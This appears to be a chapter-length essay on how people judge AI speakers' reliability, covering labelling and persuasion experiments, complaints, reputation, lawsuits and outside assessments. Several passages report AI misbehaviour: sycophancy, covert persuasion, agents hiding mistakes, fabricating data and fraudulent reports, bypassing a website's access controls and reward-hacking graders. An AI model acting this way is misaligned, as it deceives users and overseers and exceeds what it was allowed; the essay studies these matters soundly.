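Four-year-olds prefer to learn from a person who has named things correctly, but it isn't clear that they apply the same test to machines. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas summarize several studies in which young children favoured a human over a robot even when the human was inaccurate. But they also cite research in which children tended to think that artificial agents don't make mistakes and preferred them as guides.

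The child's age and the topic may explain some of the conflict. In another study they describe, older children increasingly trusted voice assistants for facts and people for personal information. These preferences didn't depend on how much the children thought each source knew, which suggests that the children were applying a rule about what machines are for rather than judging how good this one was. The studies used robots and voice assistants, and a child may respond differently to an AI speaker that can hold a long conversation.

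### Labels and warnings

If people are less watchful because they forget they are dealing with a machine, a label should help. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The researchers told some that an expert AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views shifted or how accurate they thought the message was.

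In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. An AI label lowered the article's accuracy rating slightly, by 0.163 on a five-point scale, but did not change support for the policy. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when about half the public had heard little or nothing about AI that writes text, so people may react differently now.

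Even when a label makes readers more sceptical, it may not help them tell true from false. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews experiments in which readers rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true. Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which labels on AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims with labelled images.

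An AI label tells people that the speaker is an AI, but not what its aim is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by about as much, 13.1 points, with a prominent AI label. When the researchers also revealed which side the chatbot would take, how it would argue and that it had instructions to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

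The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98 per cent of participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had been talking to an AI. Those who learned the AI's purpose argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

General warnings can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a brief warning that people can instruct an AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the AI's effect on beliefs by 48 per cent without significantly reducing participants' trust in AI generally.

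These results suggest that source vigilance works on AI speakers once people see a motive to be wary of, which they seldom do with an ordinary assistant. A warning might also make people resist sound arguments. Both studies measured how much people's views changed, but not whether those views became more accurate.

Warnings don't always weaken persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them in advance that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. The warning reduced the AI's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the true change could plausibly have been anything from a 6-point drop to a small rise. Knowing that a speaker wants to persuade you may matter less when it has good evidence, or people may worry more about a speaker that has been told to hide its aim. Nobody has yet compared these possibilities in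 a single experiment.

### Good arguments or unsupported claims?

Even a distrustful hearer can learn from a good argument, so being persuaded is not in itself a failure of vigilance. It is worrying when a hearer accepts claims that have no support or false support.

AI speakers are persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world championship debaters who chose the topics, researched them in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points towards a political position on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average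 gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more such claims were more persuasive. Confident wording does not explain the AI's advantage, because it used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though it also hedged less.

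*Just the Facts* seems to contradict this. It found that telling the AI to be brief halved its word count without detectably weakening its effect, but the AI still made about two-thirds as many claims. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, this should weaken the AI by only about a third as much as the larger cut in their study, which lowered persuasion by 4.2 points. The expected drop is therefore about 1.5 points, which would be easy to miss.

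People do seem to want some kind of evidence before they change a firmly held belief, and a fluent, friendly manner is apparently not enough. When the researchers in *Just the Facts* told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, it became much less effective. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that the AI's effect disappeared in the same kind of test.

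But people are poor at noticing when the evidence is false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Checking every claim would hardly have been practical. Looking up 37 claims at two minutes each would take well over an hour, and half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less.

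Falsehoods don't seem to give the AI an extra advantage, either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, found that an AI told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't. The test was weak because the instructions raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More worryingly, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across the study. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. An AI trained to persuade may therefore say many more false things, even if they aren't what persuades people.

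Existing knowledge offers some protection. In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, participants had usually answered the first question with confidence. When the AI disagreed with them on it, 84 per cent gave way if the AI was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On the last question, about which they were unsure, they were no more likely to give way when the AI was right than when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern from content vigilance, which depends on existing beliefs.

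Discussing a question with an AI also made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it made wrong answers more persuasive too. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no argument. Among those who disagreed with the message and were not told any correct answers along the way, 25 per cent adopted its answer when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. After a conversation, the figures were 81 and 48 per cent.

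An AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers instructed an AI to do this. It refused in 14.8 per cent of conversations, and those conversations reduced belief by 14.4 points. When the researchers told it to provide only accurate information, it persuaded people less but still increased their belief somewhat. It did this by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a user who checked every statement would find nothing wrong.

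People therefore mostly yield to what looks like evidence, but they usually have to take it on trust, as Andy did with Steve's trips to New York. An AI offers dozens of claims that people have to take on trust in a conversation where a human speaker might offer a few.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

These experiments paid people to discuss a topic they hadn't chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against one group's views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

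The open conversation changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument changed it by 1 point, which could have been chance. A combined measure of three questions did show a small shift after the covert argument, and that shift was probably real.

This isn't strong evidence that users were on their guard. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the covert group, and four in ten people in that group never saw it come up. When it did, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference, though, because Velez and colleagues estimate that covert argument moved the people it reached by only 0.068 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved people by 0.36. Passing remarks may persuade less than a sustained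 argument, whether or not anyone is suspicious.

Some users did notice. On a five-point scale, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than users of the unmodified version did for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They trusted it no less and used it about as much during the eight weeks, but they were slightly less willing to keep using it afterwards or recommend it to a friend.

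## When an AI speaker says false things, who hears of it and who pays?

A month later the animal is still lame, so the buyer knows the assistant was wrong. If a neighbour had told her the stiffness would pass, she could complain to him and then to the rest of the village. She can complain to the assistant too, but nobody else in the village will hear her. The checks and challenges that Biswas and Lin counted were all messages like this, typed by users to the assistant itself. The assistant may apologize but still give the same answer to the next person who asks about a stiff-legged animal.

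A user's complaint to an AI model can reach its developer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI can have AI models study users' replies to find out when another model has done something wrong. The developer can then correct a fault before anyone complains in public. But this is more like complaining to a trader's employer than like gossip, because other people who believed the same false answer don't learn that it was false.

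### When users complain in public

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat (2025), it praised almost any idea a user had and supported delusions. After widespread reports of this behaviour, OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

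OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's tests missed the model's flattery. None of the tests it required before a release measured flattery. The model did well on the tests that were run, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the flattery worse.

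Users' opinions therefore seem to have helped both cause and end the problem. Someone whose business plan the model praises has little reason to press thumbs-down. She has more reason to complain once she learns that it praises everyone else's plan too, which she can learn only by comparing her results with other people's. OpenAI says it looked at usage and internal signals as well as user feedback during those days, so the public complaints may not have been decisive.

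Complaints seem to have mattered more in two cases involving Anthropic, Claude's developer. In August and early September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's internal checks missed the faults at first, and that the company identified them only after many users had complained. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in a notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

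The second case concerned Claude Code, a tool for writing software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in quality in the spring of 2026 to three changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how much the tool reasoned by default, to make it faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning, so it seemed forgetful. On 16 April, it told the tool to write less, which made its code worse. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

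Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't form a clear pattern. At first, Anthropic could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback or reproduce the faults. It says the specific examples users sent in made the repair possible. Users had trouble seeing a pattern too. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that they assumed the problem was their own.

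Users who complained about Claude Code were right that it had got worse, but many also suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. It did choose to reduce the tool's reasoning, though it says it did this for speed, and outsiders cannot check. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, describes a memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief said that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power. Villagers judging that claim would want to know that it came from a competitor.

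The decline did hurt Anthropic somewhat. Nolan reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions, and that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, which compensated them a little. But its annualized revenue had more than tripled since the end of the previous year, so the loss was probably slight. After the 2025 faults, the programmer Simon Willison had also written, in *Anthropic*, that the company's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit".

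In all three cases, many people experienced the fault at about the same time, and most of the complaints were about poor quality rather than false statements. A false answer on an obscure subject is much less likely to attract attention. Suppose an assistant misleads 1,000 people a day about lame animals, one in 20 of them finds out, and one in ten of those complains. The developer receives

1,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 5 complaints a day

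If it normally receives 10,000 complaints a day, give or take a few hundred, those five will not stand out.

### What only the developer can see

Users can complain only about what they see. Developers also run models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, often in tests without customers. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

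Some of the cases involved deception. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that models hid mistakes and made up data. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

The figure of 19 covers only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. We can't infer from it how often the company's agents deceive people, or whether they do so more than the agents of a developer that publishes nothing. If the public treats a long list as a sign of bad models, a developer can protect its reputation by looking less hard for deception or publishing less of what it finds.

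Outsiders sometimes find a case themselves. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not told the public about the episode, and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI published the rules eleven days later in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Exposure led to a response here, as gossip can among people, but only because the agents had left traces on a public website.

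The rules are voluntary. Fortune (2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. A European code does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but those reports go to the authorities, not to the public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The authorities may be able to use a report to penalize a developer, but users can't use it to decide what to believe.

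To understand what a model did, developers rely partly on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model questioned several times whether it was ethical to bypass the access controls on a government website before bypassing them and downloading 24 years of data on hospital beds. This evidence may be getting weaker. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the chain of thought of its newer model Astra reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

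In the hospital case, deterrence also failed during training. An automated grader marked some of the model's answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently penalize the break-in. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it and so makes it more likely. Human raters have the same effect when they miss a confident false answer.

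### Who gets the bad name?

When the buyer does tell her neighbours, she may say that "the AI" was wrong without naming the model or company. Experiments suggest that her neighbours would then think less of other AI systems too. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In four of them, participants read that either an algorithm or a person had made mistakes in handling public benefits, then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make such mistakes elsewhere, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

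| What the first one got wrong | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (205 people) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments (300 people) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Checks for fraud (202 people with technical backgrounds) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits (502 people) | 5.44 | 4.77 |

No group read about a case without mistakes, so some of the difference could reflect a belief that algorithms are worse at this work in general. Longoni and colleagues reduced this problem in the last experiment by telling everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of such calculations are wrong. Participants there also thought that algorithms were more alike than people are (5.60 against 4.46), and this belief accounted for most of the difference. In another experiment, the difference disappeared when the researchers said that the algorithm or person belonged to a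 varied group.

Treating all algorithms as alike was probably a mistake in these examples, because government agencies buy or build their systems separately. It is sometimes reasonable with AI speakers, because an error by one assistant is good evidence about any other that runs on the same model. But people who distrust all AI because of one bad answer judge unrelated models unfairly.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied deliberate wrongdoing in *The AI Double Standard*. Participants read about a human or AI assistant that either downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a wider group was to act immorally. In the first experiment, about 720 participants rated assistants of the same kind. In the second, 684 participants rated AIs and humans in general.

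| Group that participants rated | After normal behaviour | After wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, the bad reputation spread to human assistants about as much as to chatbots, with no statistically significant difference. In the second, it spread to AIs in general but not to humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It could also be sensible, since people who have met thousands of humans learn very little about humanity from one more bad one. Even after the wrongdoing, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. The experiments measured moral judgements of a saboteur, and people may respond differently to a speaker that gives false answers.

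Some errors hurt AI's reputation more than they should. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) summarizes experiments in which people saw an AI fail at tasks that humans find easy and too readily assumed that it must be bad at harder ones, as a person would be. A chatbot's advice to eat rocks spreads more widely than a plausible wrong answer about a lame animal, although the second may mislead more people.

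A shared bad reputation also weakens deterrence. Suppose a developer can gain 10 by releasing a model carelessly, and the resulting loss of trust amounts to 12. If the whole loss falls on that developer, it ends up worse off. If four developers share the loss equally, the careless one loses only 3 and comes out ahead, while the other three each lose 3 for something they didn't do. Those three have a reason to identify the culprit publicly, but customers have a reason to discount what they say about a competitor.

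### Punishing the person who repeated it

Courts have often punished the people who passed on an AI's false statements. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge fined two lawyers $5,000 because they had not checked court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and then stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed. He did not object to lawyers using AI as such.

Courts are a good place to catch this kind of falsehood. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up each citation, and the document is signed by a named person who could lose their licence. Yet the problem has grown. A public database of court cases involving invented citations, kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, has at times gained five or six cases a day. This doesn't prove that fines are useless, because nobody knows how many lawyers now use AI and check its work, and the count also rises when judges look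 more carefully.

A lawyer who signs a document vouches for the cases in it, so he can't pass the responsibility back as Hanna did when she said, "Mary told me". The fine gives him and his colleagues a reason to check next time, but it affects the developer only if lawyers stop paying for a product that embarrasses them. Most users don't sign anything, and the buyer of the lame animal has already lost money through her mistake.

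### Suing the developer

People have also tried to make developers pay for damaging falsehoods that chatbots told about them. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) describes three complaints about ChatGPT from 2023. ChatGPT had falsely said that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, that an American radio host faced accusations of embezzlement, and that the legal scholar Jonathan Turley had groped students on a trip to Alaska. For the last claim, it cited a Washington Post article that doesn't exist.

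The mayor threatened to sue but did not go ahead. The radio host, Mark Walters, did sue, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. One reason was that ChatGPT carried warnings about its errors and the journalist who had asked about Walters quickly found out that the story was untrue. The court also saw no evidence of negligence by OpenAI, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. In August 2025, Meta settled a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and agreed to take his advice on political bias in AI.

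The Georgia court's reasoning gives developers an incentive to print warnings whether or not readers heed them. It also means a vigilant hearer can protect the developer. If the journalist had believed the story and published it, Walters would have had a stronger claim to damages, though perhaps against the journalist.

### Do people want to punish the machine?

The evidence on whom people blame is mixed. Manoli and colleagues cite a study of 248 people who blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same accident. In another study, by Stuart and Kneer, 513 people read about risky decisions by a person, an AI or a corporation, and blamed the AI least when the decision caused harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human to hold responsible instead of the machine.

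But people don't always pass the blame on to the company. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people forgave a brand more readily when an algorithm had caused the harm than when an employee had. A company could therefore benefit from letting people blame its chatbot.

In 2021, Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported two studies with 3,559 people. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that had caused harm, even though they did not think the agents had mental states, or that punishment would deter anyone or give the agents what they deserved. This fits Raihani and Bshary's suggestion that punishers often care about something other than reform.

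Punishing a human liar makes sense because he knew his statement was false and could have kept quiet. The next time he is tempted to lie, he can weigh the penalty against the gain. A developer makes its decisions months before the model answers, when it chooses how to train and test it, and nobody at the company decides what to tell the buyer about her animal. A penalty can persuade the company to reduce the number of false answers, but it can't discourage any particular one. The lawyers in *Mata* were in a different position, because the court punished them for what they did with a false answer after receiving it.

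The average penalty per false answer also matters. Suppose each false answer causes one victim $100 of harm, but only one victim in 10,000 wins that amount in compensation. The developer then pays an average of one cent per false answer, so it saves money by leaving errors alone if preventing each one costs more than that.

The Mopan Maya's rule, which does not excuse honest mistakes, might suit AI speakers better than the usual one. A court that applied it to a developer would not have to decide whether a model can believe anything, or whether the company had been careless. But developers might then make their assistants refuse to answer whenever they might be wrong.

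### When the AI is the gossip

The three complaints about ChatGPT concern damaging things it said about people. Krueger and Osler argue that this can count as gossip, even though they don't think chatbots are conscious or have motives. By their definition, which is narrower than the usual one, a speaker gossips when it tells a hearer something about an absent person that isn't common knowledge and that typically accuses the person of breaking a norm.

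Their main example is Kevin Roose, a reporter for the New York Times. In 2023 he published a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, readers sent Roose screenshots of other companies' chatbots criticizing him. Google's Gemini accused him of sensationalism, and Meta's Llama 3 produced a long attack ending with "I hate Kevin Roose".

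AI researchers think articles about the episode probably ended up in the training data of later models. Krueger and Osler call this "feral" gossip between bots. A person who tells an implausible story about a colleague risks losing the hearer's trust, so human gossip has to stay fairly believable. They argue that nothing comparable restrains a story that passes from one model to another, so it can grow more extreme without anyone noticing.

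This part of their argument has less evidence. Krueger and Osler infer that the charges began with the bots because, as far as they know, no human had made them. But a model trained on text about Roose and Sydney could produce such criticism on its own, since complaints about sensational journalism are common in its training data. To establish that gossip spreads between models, researchers could invent a person, have one model write about him, train a second model on the results and compare the two models' outputs about him. They could then extend the chain to more models to see whether the charges become more extreme.

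The harm to the victim doesn't depend on how the story began. Krueger and Osler point out that an employer who asked a chatbot about Roose might have decided not to hire him, and he might never have known why. Roose learned about the criticism only because people sent it to him. A villager might hear his neighbours' gossip about him and answer it, but nobody overhears a private conversation with a chatbot.

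A human gossiper risks retaliation from the person she accuses and a rebuke from her neighbours. An AI speaker probably risks neither, and it has no obvious stake in the people it talks about. In Wu and colleagues' model, a gossiper with no stake in either the hearer or the target has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

This makes AI gossip hard to judge. People can discount what someone says about a rival, but they will find no rivalry between a chatbot and Kevin Roose, so they may mistake the chatbot for a neutral witness even though it hasn't witnessed anything.

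A person with a motive may still be behind the story. Krueger and Osler expect people to start planting gossip where AI systems will pick it up and repeat it. A publicist could do this to flatter a film star, or an enemy to ruin someone. They think something similar has already happened in Canada, where up to 1,000 suspected bots spread influencers' inflammatory claims about Sikh activists, though those bots were social media accounts, not chatbots answering people's questions. A trader who slanders a competitor in the market may have to answer for it. If he plants the story online instead, and a villager later hears it from her AI assistant, she may have no way to trace it to him.

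## What can stand in for the reputation an AI speaker lacks?

The buyer could have taken the animal to a vet. Even if neither she nor her neighbours know him, the certificate on his wall shows that other vets once examined him and passed him. Sperber and colleagues treat such arrangements as an institutional form of epistemic vigilance. In medicine, law, accountancy and many other fields, established experts assess a newcomer's competence, an institution publishes the result as a licence or title, and anyone who falsely claims to hold one faces a penalty. A doctorate sums up years of judgements by teachers and examiners in a form that a stranger can read. Institutions also check claims, as when courts question witnesses or journals send papers to reviewers. These procedures may be inadequate or corrupt, and some institutions mainly protect an established authority, which has little to do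 with finding out what is true.

Jarczewski (2025), in *Wiser Together*, explains why it can be reasonable to rely on such a label. A person's "epistemic reputation" is second-order evidence, which means the buyer can use it to judge the vet's reliability but not the leg itself. Someone choosing between two experts could compare their arguments, ask other experts, look up credentials, consider each one's interests and examine their track records. Relying on reputation saves much of this work, because other people have already looked at the credentials and the record. Jarczewski compares reputations to the signs in a metro system, since good trains don't help passengers who can't find the platform. But privileged people can have inflated reputations and newcomers can go unrecognized, so he regards reputations as useful evidence that better evidence can override.

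His account covers groups and institutions as well as people, so a developer can have an epistemic reputation. But a developer's reputation is only a rough guide to what one of its models will say next, so researchers and companies have tried narrower substitutes. The buyer sees the vet's certificate while she decides whether to believe him, and it will still describe the same man next month. The substitutes for an AI's reputation may lack these advantages.

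### Published tests

Developers and researchers publish benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. Some test factual knowledge, and others test whether each claim in an answer matches a source document. Calibration tests compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence. But a model that is 60 per cent confident in every answer and gets 60 per cent right is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

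Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, itself an AI developer, review this kind of testing in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). They report that models still produce falsehoods, tend to be overconfident and often confuse established fact with inference, opinion or speculation. They also criticize most factual benchmarks for using narrow questions about a fixed body of text, when assistants increasingly search for new information. For example, a model that learns there is a new pope should also change what it says about the Catholic Church's views, but a fixed list of questions won't show whether it does.

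An overall score can also hide a weakness in the subject a user cares about. Suppose 2 per cent of a test's questions are about lame animals. A model that gets 60 per cent of those right and 98 per cent of the rest still scores 97 per cent overall.

Other tests check for deception instead of error. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which covered strategic deception and sabotage and compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions. A model could do well on such a test and still be wrong about lame animals. The result also applies to only one version, so somebody has to repeat the test when the developer replaces that version. A user won't normally see any of these scores unless she looks for them.

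### Outside assessors

The company that made a model holds some of the most useful evidence about it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. It has therefore begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, so they can examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their findings. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

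Three weeks after the announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much this power can matter. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

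Assessors with access to confidential material can still find things that outsiders would miss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. In a confidential version, which METR read, the company was less certain. It put its central estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. Assessors can also influence what a company publishes. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version in the ways METR's updated review described.

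OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. These groups choose their own methods, and their results supplement the company's tests. For GPT-5, they looked for deception and attempts to undermine human oversight, among other risks.

Unlike a model, these assessors have reputations to lose. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. But they still need that company's permission to see inside it, which could make them reluctant to offend it.

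An assessment of a company may stay relevant longer than a test of one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. It assesses the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, so the buyer can't use it to decide whether to believe an answer about her animal. EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would particularly help with updates, because assessors could rerun them on each new version.

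### Labels and links beside the answer

A developer can put a confidence rating or a list of sources right next to an answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed 5,151 American adults who used AI one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Some screenshots had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree", while others had none of these.

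Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Answers labeled high-confidence averaged 3.77, and those labeled low-confidence averaged 3.62. The researchers had attached these labels to right and wrong answers alike, so a meaningless label affected belief about as much as whether the answer was right. Trustworthy labels might help users, but unreliable ones would mislead them just as easily.

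Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between types of label disappeared. On a five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell further when the chatbot had seemed confident about its mistake, just as people lose more trust in witnesses who are confident but wrong. But users who never learn the right answer won't adjust their trust in this way.

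People also disagree about what a confidence rating means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it showed how much of the answer was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, only 39 said they never verified AI answers and 14 said they always did. Those who checked mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the AI's sources. Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged fewer than three in ten answers within the chat. Both findings could be right, because chat logs don't record what people look up elsewhere. But people may also exaggerate how often they check.

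A link to a genuine source offers more than a rating does because the user can follow it to someone who knows the subject. But some interviewees had followed AI links to pages that didn't exist, and one said she wouldn't click if she was in a rush. The experiment couldn't test the main benefit of sources because participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the links. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an AI, although they still sometimes relied on it too much.

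Developers also have to recalibrate confidence ratings for every new model, whereas a link to a vet's signed report leads to the same report whichever model found it.

### Giving AI speakers an identity

Marchal and colleagues propose a wider set of arrangements, in which AI systems show competence in each field, make claims that others can test, and behave as a good human informant would, for instance by admitting the limits of their knowledge. To make its claims testable, a system would list the evidence behind a conclusion and say what would overturn it. The assistant might tell the buyer that the stiffness should pass within a few days if the animal has only strained a muscle, and that she should call a vet if it doesn't. If the stiffness lasted longer, she would know to stop believing the answer.

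They also suggest that AI agents carry hard-to-forge digital credentials that name the developer, the model version and the main training data. Developers would publicly log significant updates and retract outputs that prove false. This helps because a product keeps its name when the model behind it changes. If each answer carried a version number, people could attach complaints and test results to the right model, and could tell from the update log when those results no longer applied.

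Marchal and colleagues don't test whether these proposals would improve anyone's beliefs. They acknowledge that a credential shows where an answer came from but not whether it is true. The system could fail if major developers opted out, and records of who produced what could help governments or companies spy on people. Users may ignore a detailed explanation, or trust an answer more just because it comes with one. A model's account of its reasoning may also not describe how it reached the answer.

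Even a perfect credential would do little for a buyer who doesn't know what the model's version number means. She would need a person or a program to look up the model's record for her.

### Can an AI be vigilant on someone's behalf?

People already let machines assess sources for them. Sperber and colleagues point out that Google's ranking treats a link to a page as a judgement that the page is worth reading, and combines millions of these judgements into a list. Users know little about how the ranking works, but they have seen it succeed, and they can still judge the pages for themselves. An AI assistant that reads the pages and returns only a conclusion takes over judging the pages too, so it matters whether the assistant is vigilant.

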